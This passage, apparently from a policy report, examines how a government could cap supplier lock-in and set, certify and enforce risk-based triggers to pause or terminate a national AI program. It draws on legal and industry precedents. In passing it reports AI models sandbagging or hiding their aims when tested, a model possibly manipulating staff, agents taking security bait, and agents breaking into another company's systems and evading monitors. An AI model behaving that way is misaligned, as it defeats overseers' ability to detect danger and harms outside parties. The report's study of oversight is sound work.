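| Cap on each firm's share | Helps if it covers actual use | Little help, and may add defenders | Less work for the best supplier |
| Second source, another firm able to do the same work | Helps | May make it harder | Duplicate development |
| Government ownership of data and facilities | Helps | Helps with leases and access, but leaves sites to defend | Large early spending |
| Portable software | Helps | Helps only if agencies can also work without AI | Extra testing and fewer special features |
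| Limits on contractors advising on renewal | Some help | Helps | Less expert advice |

A cap of 40 percent would force a program to use at least three firms and keep the index at or below 3,600. But the Pentagon's 2025 awards, at 25 percent per firm, would have easily met that cap even though classified work depended on Claude. The cap should therefore apply to each model's share of the work in the most important systems, including work that reaches it through another contractor. It should also count firms that share an owner or cloud supplier as one.

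A second supplier can be expensive. The Heritage Foundation points out that a new submarine builder would need billions of dollars for a shipyard. The F-35 once had a second engine, from General Electric and Rolls-Royce, whose supporters said competition would save money. The Pentagon began trying to end it in 2006, but the backup supplier had gained its own defenders in Congress, which kept funding the engine until the House voted 233 to 198 against it in February 2011. The Pentagon ended the contract that April, after the government had spent about $3 billion.

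For AI, a second supplier is cheap if the government only needs another existing commercial model. If the program trains its own secret models, a second supplier would need its own laboratory, chips and researchers. The two laboratories might race each other, and the government would have two sets of model weights to guard.

A government that owns a program's sites can replace the contractor that runs them. The University of California alone ran Los Alamos, the government-owned nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, from 1943 to 2006. The government has changed the operator twice since then, and most of the staff and work stayed. An AI program on government sites could replace its contractor in the same way, but the sites' workers and local politicians would still want the program to continue.

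Owning a building is also of limited use if the contractor controls what runs inside it. The Pentagon's 2022 report recommended addressing limits on the department's intellectual property rights (Edwards, 2022, *Pentagon report assesses competition in defense industrial base*). Clifford Chance describes the risk when only the original maker can supply an upgrade. An AI contract could give the government its own copies of the training data, test results and instructions it paid for, in formats another company can use. Companies would probably charge more for those rights.

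Portable software lets an agency replace one model with another without rebuilding everything around it. Agencies would have to test such replacements regularly, because two models can respond differently to the same instructions. They could also hold exercises with every advanced model switched off, so that staff remember how to do essential work without one. Those exercises would take time, but they would make ending the program less frightening.

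Contractors should have no vote on the bodies that decide whether to renew a program, and an independent auditor should check their estimates of what an exit would cost. When Cameron defended Britain's second carrier, he cited the shipbuilder's own statement about the cost. Reviewers still need contractors' technical knowledge, and could hear their evidence in public where secrecy allows. A ban on lobbying would go too far, because the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government. Judge Lin's ruling is also a warning against punishing a contractor for what it says.

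## What risk finding could trigger termination?

Low exit costs and backup suppliers make a national AI program easier to stop, but a government also has to decide when to stop it. A termination trigger settles part of that decision in advance. The Nunn-McCurdy Act ties its trigger to the cost of weapons. A trigger for AI would have to depend on a finding of danger, which is much harder to measure.

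Most current proposals build on "if-then commitments", which Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and explained in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and if necessary must delay releasing or developing the model until the safeguards are ready. Karnofsky calls X a tripwire capability, and his main example is the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Transformer, a publication about AI, also credits the testing organization METR, the researcher Paul Christiano and the British government with pioneering the approach.

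Karnofsky hoped that if-then commitments would appeal to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Those who expect danger soon would expect the commitments to lead to real safeguards, while skeptics would expect them to require little more than some tests. But an if-then commitment normally ends with better safeguards and more work on the model, whereas a termination trigger must also allow for closing the program.

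### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has six parts. In an invented rule about hacking, they might look like this:

1. The indicator is what someone measures, here whether a model can break into well-defended computers without human help.
2. The threshold is the result that counts, such as success against any two of ten test systems.
3. The test procedure covers who runs the test, when and how. An outside team might run it before each new stage of training, with the model's safeguards switched off.
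4. The default consequence is what happens if nobody acts after the finding. In this rule, training stops.
5. The time limit is how long that consequence lasts before a harsher one replaces it. The program might close after 180 days.
6. The conditions for restarting are what the program must show before then, such as safeguards that two outside teams have failed to defeat.

The test procedure is often the hardest part to write. The most direct test of Karnofsky's example would be to give novices the model and see whether they could build the weapon, but testers obviously can't do that. They mostly use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these tasks probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that does well may lack it too. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards become compulsory once test results put the model near the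 tripwire, although this causes more false alarms.

Models also gain abilities during training, so the timing of tests matters. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a government-led project report on its models at regular intervals, each time training increases by a set amount, and whenever a listed ability appears. OpenAI's rule called for new tests after a doubling of "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's was a sixfold one.

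A termination trigger based on risk findings can fail if a model may proceed when its test is late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to evaluate models before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. If understaffing delayed the center's work, models could be released without a completed evaluation. A national program should instead hold a model back until its test is complete.

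The same review warns about undefined terms such as "critical safety incident". Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, nobody had settled which incidents were "critical" enough to report.

### Four kinds of finding

| Kind of finding | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | A model can break into well-defended systems unaided | Can come before any harm | Tests may miss the ability |
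| Incident | A model escapes from its test environment | Hard to dismiss as speculation | Comes after something has gone wrong |
| Failure to show safety | Developers can't make a convincing case by the deadline | The program has to prove its point | May stop safe models too |
| Outside event | Foreign spies steal the model weights | Covers dangers that tests of the model can't find | Stopping may not undo the damage |

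Some capability measures are simple but provide little information about danger. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on a capability ceiling and stay below it until they could monitor their models better. He suggested perplexity as one measure, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score is better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, its logarithm was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they would be.

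Laboratories would have to use the same data to compare perplexity scores, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its score from an earlier training stage. Pachocki's essay therefore recommends combining several measures. Perplexity could help officials decide when to start testing for dangerous abilities, but it alone would be a poor reason to close a program.

People may also revise a capability threshold once a model reaches it. The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a rule from 2020 that would have paused AI development if a model seemed to deceive people or pretend to share their aims. Models have since done this, so the essay argues that companies should pause now. A skeptic could reply that this rule would have been too crude, since a model can deceive someone in an experiment without being able to do much damage. That may be right, but people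 will have a similar argument for every revision. A law could let officials change a threshold only for models whose training has not begun.

Incidents are easier to recognize, and a near miss can reveal a danger that no one thought to test for. But an incident trigger comes too late if the incident is an irreversible disaster, so it should cover minor escapes as well as serious harm.

Requiring the program to show that its models are safe reverses the burden of proof. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the program to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Nuclear regulators already work this way. US reactor designers have to show that a large core meltdown would be expected less than once in 10,000 years.

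Nobody yet knows how to make such a case for a very advanced model. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also called for structured safety documents before any further frontier reinforcement learning (training by reward). But it described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". This trigger could amount to a ban on advanced training if reviewers applied the nuclear standard strictly, but it would stop very little if they accepted whatever evidence existed.

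The theft of model weights is the hardest outside event to plan for. Stopping the program would not recover the weights, and the program's supporters would argue for building something better before the thief could catch up. But a program that has lost one model may well lose the next. A first theft could trigger a pause in new training until the program has fixed its security, and a second could trigger termination.

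### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose a program has a 5 percent chance of producing a dangerous model. A test detects 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly raises an alarm for 10 percent of safe ones. The chance that an alarm is right is:

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.040 / 0.135 ≈ 30%

About seven alarms in ten would be false, because there are so many more safe models than dangerous ones. If termination required alarms from two independent tests of the same quality, an alarm would be much more reliable:

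(0.05 × 0.80²) / (0.05 × 0.80² + 0.95 × 0.10²) = 0.0320 / 0.0415 ≈ 77%

But both tests would detect only 64 percent of the dangerous models, so the program would miss more than a third of them.

An alarm that is probably false can still justify stopping. In the invented example at the start of this report, with 80 left to spend, finishing a good program brought a net gain of 120 and finishing a bad one a loss of 480. Stopping is better whenever the chance of a bad outcome is above 120 / (120 + 480), or 20 percent. On those figures, a single alarm would be enough. A legislature would be hard to persuade, because the program's defenders could truthfully say the model was probably safe.

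The program could make the problem easier by pausing training after the first alarm and then running the second test. If that test also raised an alarm, the chance of danger would be 77 percent and the program would close. If it did not, the chance would fall to about 9 percent and training could resume.

Frequent testing produces more false alarms. A safe model that faces four such tests has a 34 percent chance of setting off at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. After a few false alarms, the staff may stop taking alarms seriously.

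The 77 percent figure also depends on the two tests making different mistakes. If they always made the same ones, adding the second test would leave the figure at 30 percent. Tests that use similar questions could easily share mistakes. More seriously, Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell when someone is testing them and may deliberately perform badly or hide their aims. Such a model could pass several tests for the same reason.

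OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of this kind of behavior, in which OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went after the bait in 56 percent of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may behave better, or it may have recognized the bait and avoided it. Evidence from its ordinary work, or from studying its internal computations, would help show which explanation is right.

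### Pausing and terminating

A pause stops some work for a while but leaves the staff, contracts and model weights in place. Termination ends the program's legal power to operate, closes its contracts and removes any expectation of a restart. Because a pause is less disruptive and easier to reverse, weaker evidence can justify it.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants both junior staff and national leaders to be able to halt a training run. A technician who suspected an imminent danger could tell a designated colleague, who would carry out the halt. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The technician would have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams within about an hour. Longer halts would need more senior approval, and an oversight board would ultimately decide whether to resume.

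The president could also order a halt, perhaps because of an international crisis the technicians didn't know about. The data center would be cut off from outside networks for security, so the order would go through the same designated person rather than a remote switch.

Other dangerous workplaces have similar rules. Any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop production. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a spy or disgruntled employee in an AI project could use this power for sabotage. A halt would need senior approval after the first hour, which would limit the damage. Developers also save copies of a model as they train it, so a short halt would waste computing time but lose little finished work.

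Besides these emergency halts, the project would stop at fixed checkpoints: before the main training run, after it, before staff use the model in their own work, and before the model gets access to any new system. At each checkpoint the technical team would present a safety case, and the project could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. This is the right default because the model does not advance when the board is divided or undecided.

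A project could still stay paused for years, with its staff and hardware ready to restart. A legislature could turn a pause into termination by setting a date on which the program's legal authority and funding end unless the board has accepted a safety case. The program's leaders would have a strong incentive to produce a safety case and to pressure the people judging it.

### Company thresholds in 2026

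AI companies have already tried parts of this system themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before its safeguards are ready.

Anthropic had made one of the clearest commitments of this kind, but it dropped its pledge to pause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change was smaller than it seemed, because the earlier policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it, as Hastings-Woodhouse had pointed out in 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* covers the same situation, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI could adjust its requirements in response to a rival's release if overall risk did not rise.

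The companies have a point, because one developer's pause does little good if the others carry on. But a pledge with this exception stops binding a developer when competition is fiercest, which is also when the developer is most tempted to cut corners. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single national project would avoid the problem, since it would have no domestic competitors and could apply one set of thresholds. That would end the race between American companies, but the project's leaders could still cite China as a reason to ignore a warning.

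OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main risk thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI can't release a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model at the Critical level needs such safeguards during development too. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

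On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released Astra two days later, but limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers.

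The threshold led to stronger safeguards before release, as an if-then commitment should. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to get around its hacking rules, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the model reached the framework's highest level and was on sale within four weeks of the first warning. A government that copied this threshold would run a more careful program but have no rule for ending it.

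Incidents led to more abrupt halts. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run until August 28. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that a configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access on September 20, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

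OpenAI also introduced a small but well-designed trigger after the July incident. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI has since built controls that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as running the models it covers.

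Exame, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI dropped its plans to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in the fall after the model did worse in safety tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed the model among those the company was holding back and described a safety review that models must now pass before each new stage.

OpenAI was applying these rules when Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework. The revision may well make the rules stricter, since OpenAI wants them to cover training more fully, but the company could also loosen them because it sets them itself.

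Anthropic delayed training and paused releases without an incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had moved the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reported the pause in the general release of new advanced models in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

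Amodei also wants a law that could block the training or use of a model if its abilities pass set limits without comparable progress in safeguards. He suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that people can't control, thinks slowing down is not enough.

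Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general halt but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is the only commitment here that resembles termination, and it lacks an indicator, a threshold and a deadline. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly objects, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei does not explain how he would recognize that the time to stop had come.

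### When the US government paused virus research

The US government has paused dangerous research before, in the case of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new abilities. The most disputed experiments make viruses more harmful or more contagious to learn how a pandemic might start. In 2011, two teams announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories had a series of accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax.

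That October the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily. Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), later said the pause had halted 21 projects and his agency had then let 10 of them continue. The rule covered experiments that officials could "reasonably" expect to make these viruses more dangerous in mammals, so someone had to predict the result of each experiment before deciding whether the pause applied.

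The pause had no end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy on such research. Officials spent three years on studies, public meetings and advice from outside experts. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services set up a panel to review risky projects before funding them. Creating this procedure met the government's condition for restarting, even though the government had not found that the experiments had become safer. By early 2019 the panel had approved two of the bird flu projects.

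This was still a real halt and lasted much longer than any of the company pauses of 2026. It was fairly easy to impose because the projects were small, few people outside virology depended on them, and the government only had to withhold its own grants. It could not stop privately funded or foreign laboratories. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on dangerous gain-of-function research, again until officials had written a new policy.

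One grant from this period had its own trigger. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover experiments on bat coronaviruses by EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that worked with a laboratory in Wuhan. But it told EcoHealth to stop and report immediately if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said EcoHealth had failed to promptly report an experiment in which an altered virus made mice sicker. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in 2018. NIH also said the viruses in these experiments were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have started the pandemic. The grant's rule had a clear indicator, threshold and consequence, but NIH relied on EcoHealth to report its own results.

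## Who should certify that a trigger has been met?

A national AI program would need a certifier more independent than EcoHealth, which reported on its own experiments. The certifier has to see and understand the evidence, be free to deliver bad news, and act before it is too late. Its finding also needs legal force. None of the obvious candidates meets all of these requirements.

| Candidate | Access to evidence | Technical skill | Independence | Speed | Legal authority in the US |
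|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program head | Full | High | Very low | Hours | Only what superiors or a statute delegate |
| Cabinet secretary | Good, but mostly through the program's own reports | Depends on staff | Low | Days | Strong, if a statute assigns the decision |
| President | Whatever agencies send up, plus intelligence on rivals | Depends on advisers | Low for the president who began the program | Hours | Can halt work but not withhold appropriated money |
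| Expert board | Depends on its statute | High | High, if members are hard to dismiss | Days or weeks | Strong, if it sits in the executive branch |
| Outside evaluator | What the program allows | High | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Weeks | None; it can only advise |
| Legislature | Poor for secret work | Low | Often high after an election | Months | Strong, by passing a law or refusing money |
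| Foreign party | Poor without inspection rights | Varies | High, but it may want the program to fail | Weeks | None without a treaty or statute |

The people who know most about a program usually want it to continue. Defense secretaries have nearly always certified that weapons programs should continue after breaching the Nunn-McCurdy cost limits. A newly elected legislator may have no attachment to the program, but can't act on a secret test result that nobody has shared with them.

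Slow certification is easier to fix than a conflict of interest. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the US system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

### What the US Constitution allows

Congress discovered some of the legal limits when it tried to restrain its own spending. The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its Senate sponsors, capped the federal deficit at $171.9 billion for 1986 and lowered the cap each year until it reached zero in 1991. The law enforced the caps with automatic cuts:

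1. The budget offices of the White House and Congress forecast the deficit and calculated the cuts needed to meet the cap.
2. They sent their figures to the Comptroller General, the head of GAO, who reviewed them and made the final finding.
3. If the forecast exceeded the cap, in most years by more than $10 billion, the president had to order the cuts the Comptroller General had specified. Half came from defense and half from other spending, with exemptions for Social Security and some other programs.
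4. Congress could avoid the cuts by passing savings of its own before the order took effect.

The Comptroller General seemed a good certifier because he had a 15-year term and a large staff of auditors. But Congress could remove him for reasons such as neglect of duty. Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against the law, sued. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that Congress can't put an official it can remove in charge of carrying out a law. Justice Byron White objected that Congress had never removed a Comptroller General, and that doing so would require the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto. The majority thought the possibility of removal was enough to make the official answer to Congress.

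In 1987 Congress gave the final finding to the White House budget office, whose director the president can dismiss. The same law raised the 1988 deficit cap from $108 billion to $144 billion and moved the balanced-budget deadline to 1993, but the 1988 deficit was still $155 billion. In 1990 the deficit was $221 billion against a cap of $100 billion. By that summer the budget office was forecasting automatic cuts of about $85 billion for the next year, which hardly anyone in Washington would accept. Congress and President George H. W. Bush replaced the system that November.

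The trigger depended on a deficit forecast made around the start of the fiscal year, and no further cuts followed if the forecast proved too low. The White House could lower the forecast by assuming strong economic growth, and Congress could move a payment, such as a military payday, into a different fiscal year. An independent certifier might have resisted the optimistic forecasts but could not have stopped Congress from raising the caps. The law may still have done some good, since the deficit fell from about 5 percent of the economy in 1986 to less than 3 percent in 1989. A risk trigger would be open to similar manipulation if the program's own staff supplied the forecasts.

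An earlier case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983), prevents one chamber of Congress from acting as the certifier. Immigration law had allowed either chamber to cancel the attorney general's decision to let someone stay in the country. In 1975 the House cancelled such a decision for Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his visa. The Supreme Court ruled that this "legislative veto" was legislation, so both chambers had to pass it and send it to the president.

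Congress could make the trigger work like a sunset clause, so that the program's authority lapses after a certified finding that the trigger has been met unless a new law continues it. Either chamber could then end the program by declining to pass that law.

A private evaluator probably couldn't make a binding finding either. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy program that relied on a private company's calculations, because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final decision. An evaluator of an AI program could supply evidence for an official to adopt or reject.

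An expert board inside the executive branch would avoid the problem in *Bowsher*, but the president might dismiss its members. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of two independent boards, despite statutes protecting them, while they sued to keep their jobs. Congress could remove some of the incentive to empty a board by barring any model from moving to its next stage while the board has too few members to vote.

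### Certifiers in medicine, nuclear safety and diplomacy

Clinical trials can hide early results from the people who want the treatment to succeed. In a large drug trial, patients and their doctors usually don't know who is getting the drug. At planned intervals, a statistician outside the trial team compares the groups and shows the results only to a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no financial stake in the drug. The committee then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial.

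Repeated checks produce false alarms here too. If a committee checked a useless drug five times at the usual 5 percent standard, it would wrongly see an effect in about 14 percent of trials. One common remedy, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, starts with a very high threshold and lowers it as data accumulate. With five checks, the difference between the groups has to exceed 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04 standard errors in turn. Committees often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, and reviewers of an AI program should do the same, because waiting for near certainty could be dangerous.

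A trial in the late 1980s tested drugs that doctors already gave to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, but the monitoring committee found that the drugs were killing patients, and the investigators stopped giving two of them in April 1989. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on those two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. A review that looked only at heartbeats would have passed the drugs, because they had met their performance target.

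The trial's sponsor still makes the final decision and normally pays the committee, but ignoring the committee is risky. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine was 79 percent effective in a US trial. The monitoring committee told the company and a government health institute that the figure might be based on outdated data. The institute published the concern within a day, and AstraZeneca soon revised the figure to 76 percent. An AI program could copy this arrangement by sending safety results to the certifier before the program's leaders saw them, and by letting the certifier report directly to someone outside the program.

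Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants. It has up to five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and no more than three can belong to one party. The department must give the board access and answer its recommendations, but it can reject them, and the board has no power to stop operations.

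Even so, the board's advice can matter. The board had been criticizing weaknesses in the precautions against accidental chain reactions at Los Alamos's plutonium facility, and in 2013 the laboratory's director halted most work there because of them. But in 2018 an Energy Department order narrowed the board's access to sites and documents, and Congress had to pass a law the following year to strengthen its access rights. By late 2025 vacancies had left the board without a quorum.

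The 2015 Iran nuclear deal gave complaints much greater force. Under its "snapback" procedure, any country in the deal could notify the UN Security Council that it believed Iran had seriously breached the deal. Sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran, as they could have under the Council's normal rules.

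Britain, France and Germany used the procedure on August 28, 2025. UN inspectors had reported that Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, far above the deal's 3.67 percent limit. On September 19 only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Russia and China called the move illegal and refused to recognize it.

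The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, but 13 Security Council members objected and the attempt failed. So an agreement needs to settle who can complain and whether a party keeps that right after withdrawing. Allies building AGI together could let any partner stop training unless the others voted to resume. Giving a rival that right would be much harder to justify, since the rival could gain by stopping a safe program.

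### What AI overseers can see and order

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board for a US project, with stronger powers than the nuclear safety board it partly copies. An act of Congress would make its decisions binding and give it the same access to data centers, information and staff as onsite contractors. It could refuse to allow a training run at a new level of computing power, or the use of a model for particular kinds of research inside the program. To limit the board's power, she would leave strategic uses of AI and negotiations with rivals to others.

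Nothing operating in late 2026 has comparable authority. On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an "independent committee of the board of directors", meaning each company's own board. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

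At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by December 31. They aim to have the board committee meet by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems. Its directors could presumably press for a halt, but the accord does not specify when they should, and they also have duties to shareholders.

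On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times reports that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and that it has 120 days to write a report for the president. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, it plans to develop ways for laboratories to warn the government of breaches and other incidents, but did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would handle enforcement.

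Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is in charge of incident reporting. His department is also a major customer of several laboratories, which may help him understand the systems better but also gives him an interest in keeping them available.

Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside an AI company, see the most. Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and access close to that of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR staff can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto publication, and METR can publicly dispute them.

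OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September, but the agreements the company signed with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November were more limited. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the agreements break that promise and that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR's first assessment, for example, covers a single large training run.

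| Overseer | What it may see | What it may order |
|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board | Whatever onsite contractors can | A halt to training or to internal use of a model |
| External auditors under the accord | What each company agrees to show | Nothing |
| Board committees under the accord | Reports from staff and auditors | Repairs; the accord sets no rule for halting |
| Super Intelligence Force | Incident warnings, under procedures it is still developing | Nothing new; other agencies enforce existing law |
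| METR at Anthropic | Nearly what the company's risk staff see | Nothing, but it can publish |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, records and staff | Nothing; they can publish within limits |

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators post resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison works for access but misses a large difference in power, since a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice.

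### Evidence that the program controls

An evaluator who depends on a program for access has a reason to avoid offending the people who run it. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear that trade secrets would leak. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek to approve whole reports. The companies have secrets worth protecting, but those secrets can include information relevant to how dangerous a model is.

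A company can also influence a finding by choosing whom the evaluators interview. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will select the employees Apollo can interview. Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's own announcement also describes this limit. Apollo can publish what it learns in those interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

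Payment also makes evaluators dependent on the companies they evaluate. Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such ties. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it has other funding, but it still needs the companies to give it access.

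Limited access can still produce useful evidence. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. But outsiders may have more material than they can review. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers had six days on site. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work they found unreliable.

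In a classified government program, evaluators would also lose the power to publish, their main power now. The certifier would need security clearance, a legal right to see the evidence, and named recipients in Congress who must receive its findings. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the program. The Defense Department's inspector general already works similarly. Its reports go to Congress twice a year and become public within 60 days, minus the secret parts.

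Congress could make evaluators less dependent on the program by paying them from a separate appropriation and having another body choose them. It could also count withheld evidence against the program, so that refusing access would delay the next stage.

### Who has to prove what

Hastings-Woodhouse's supermajority rule puts the burden of proof on the program. To see how much this matters, suppose a board has five members who judge independently, each with a 70 percent chance of recognizing a dangerous model and a 20 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one.

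| Voting rule | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Four votes needed to continue | 97% | 26% |
| Three votes needed to stop | 84% | 6% |
| Four votes needed to stop | 53% | 1% |

The members and the evidence are the same in each row. The first rule stops almost twice as many dangerous models as the last, but it also holds back about a quarter of the safe ones. Holding back that many safe models is acceptable for a pause that the board can lift once it has better evidence, but it would be hard to defend for permanent termination. As with the paired tests in the last section, the first rule would stop fewer dangerous models if the members made the same mistakes.

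The choice of experts matters as much as the voting rule. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who knew the ideas were more worried. Greater knowledge may have made them worry, or worried people may have read more about the subject. Either way, a president who picked only one kind of expert would largely decide the outcome. Requiring members from both parties would not solve this, because people in the same party disagree about AI.

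### The case for elected leaders

Experts can estimate the chance that a model is dangerous, but voters have not asked them to decide how much danger the country should accept. That decision also depends on what rivals are doing. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the federal government has classified intelligence that no private company can replicate. If a foreign program were about to produce an uncontrolled system, a president might reasonably accept more risk at home to prevent it. Voters could later remove a president, but not a board, for judging badly.

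This is a good argument against giving a board the final word on whether the program should exist, but a weaker one for letting the president decide whether the evidence meets a threshold. A president who has staked their reputation on the program is a poor judge of bad news about it. Voters can't punish the president for a bad finding that stays secret, and the next election may come too late.

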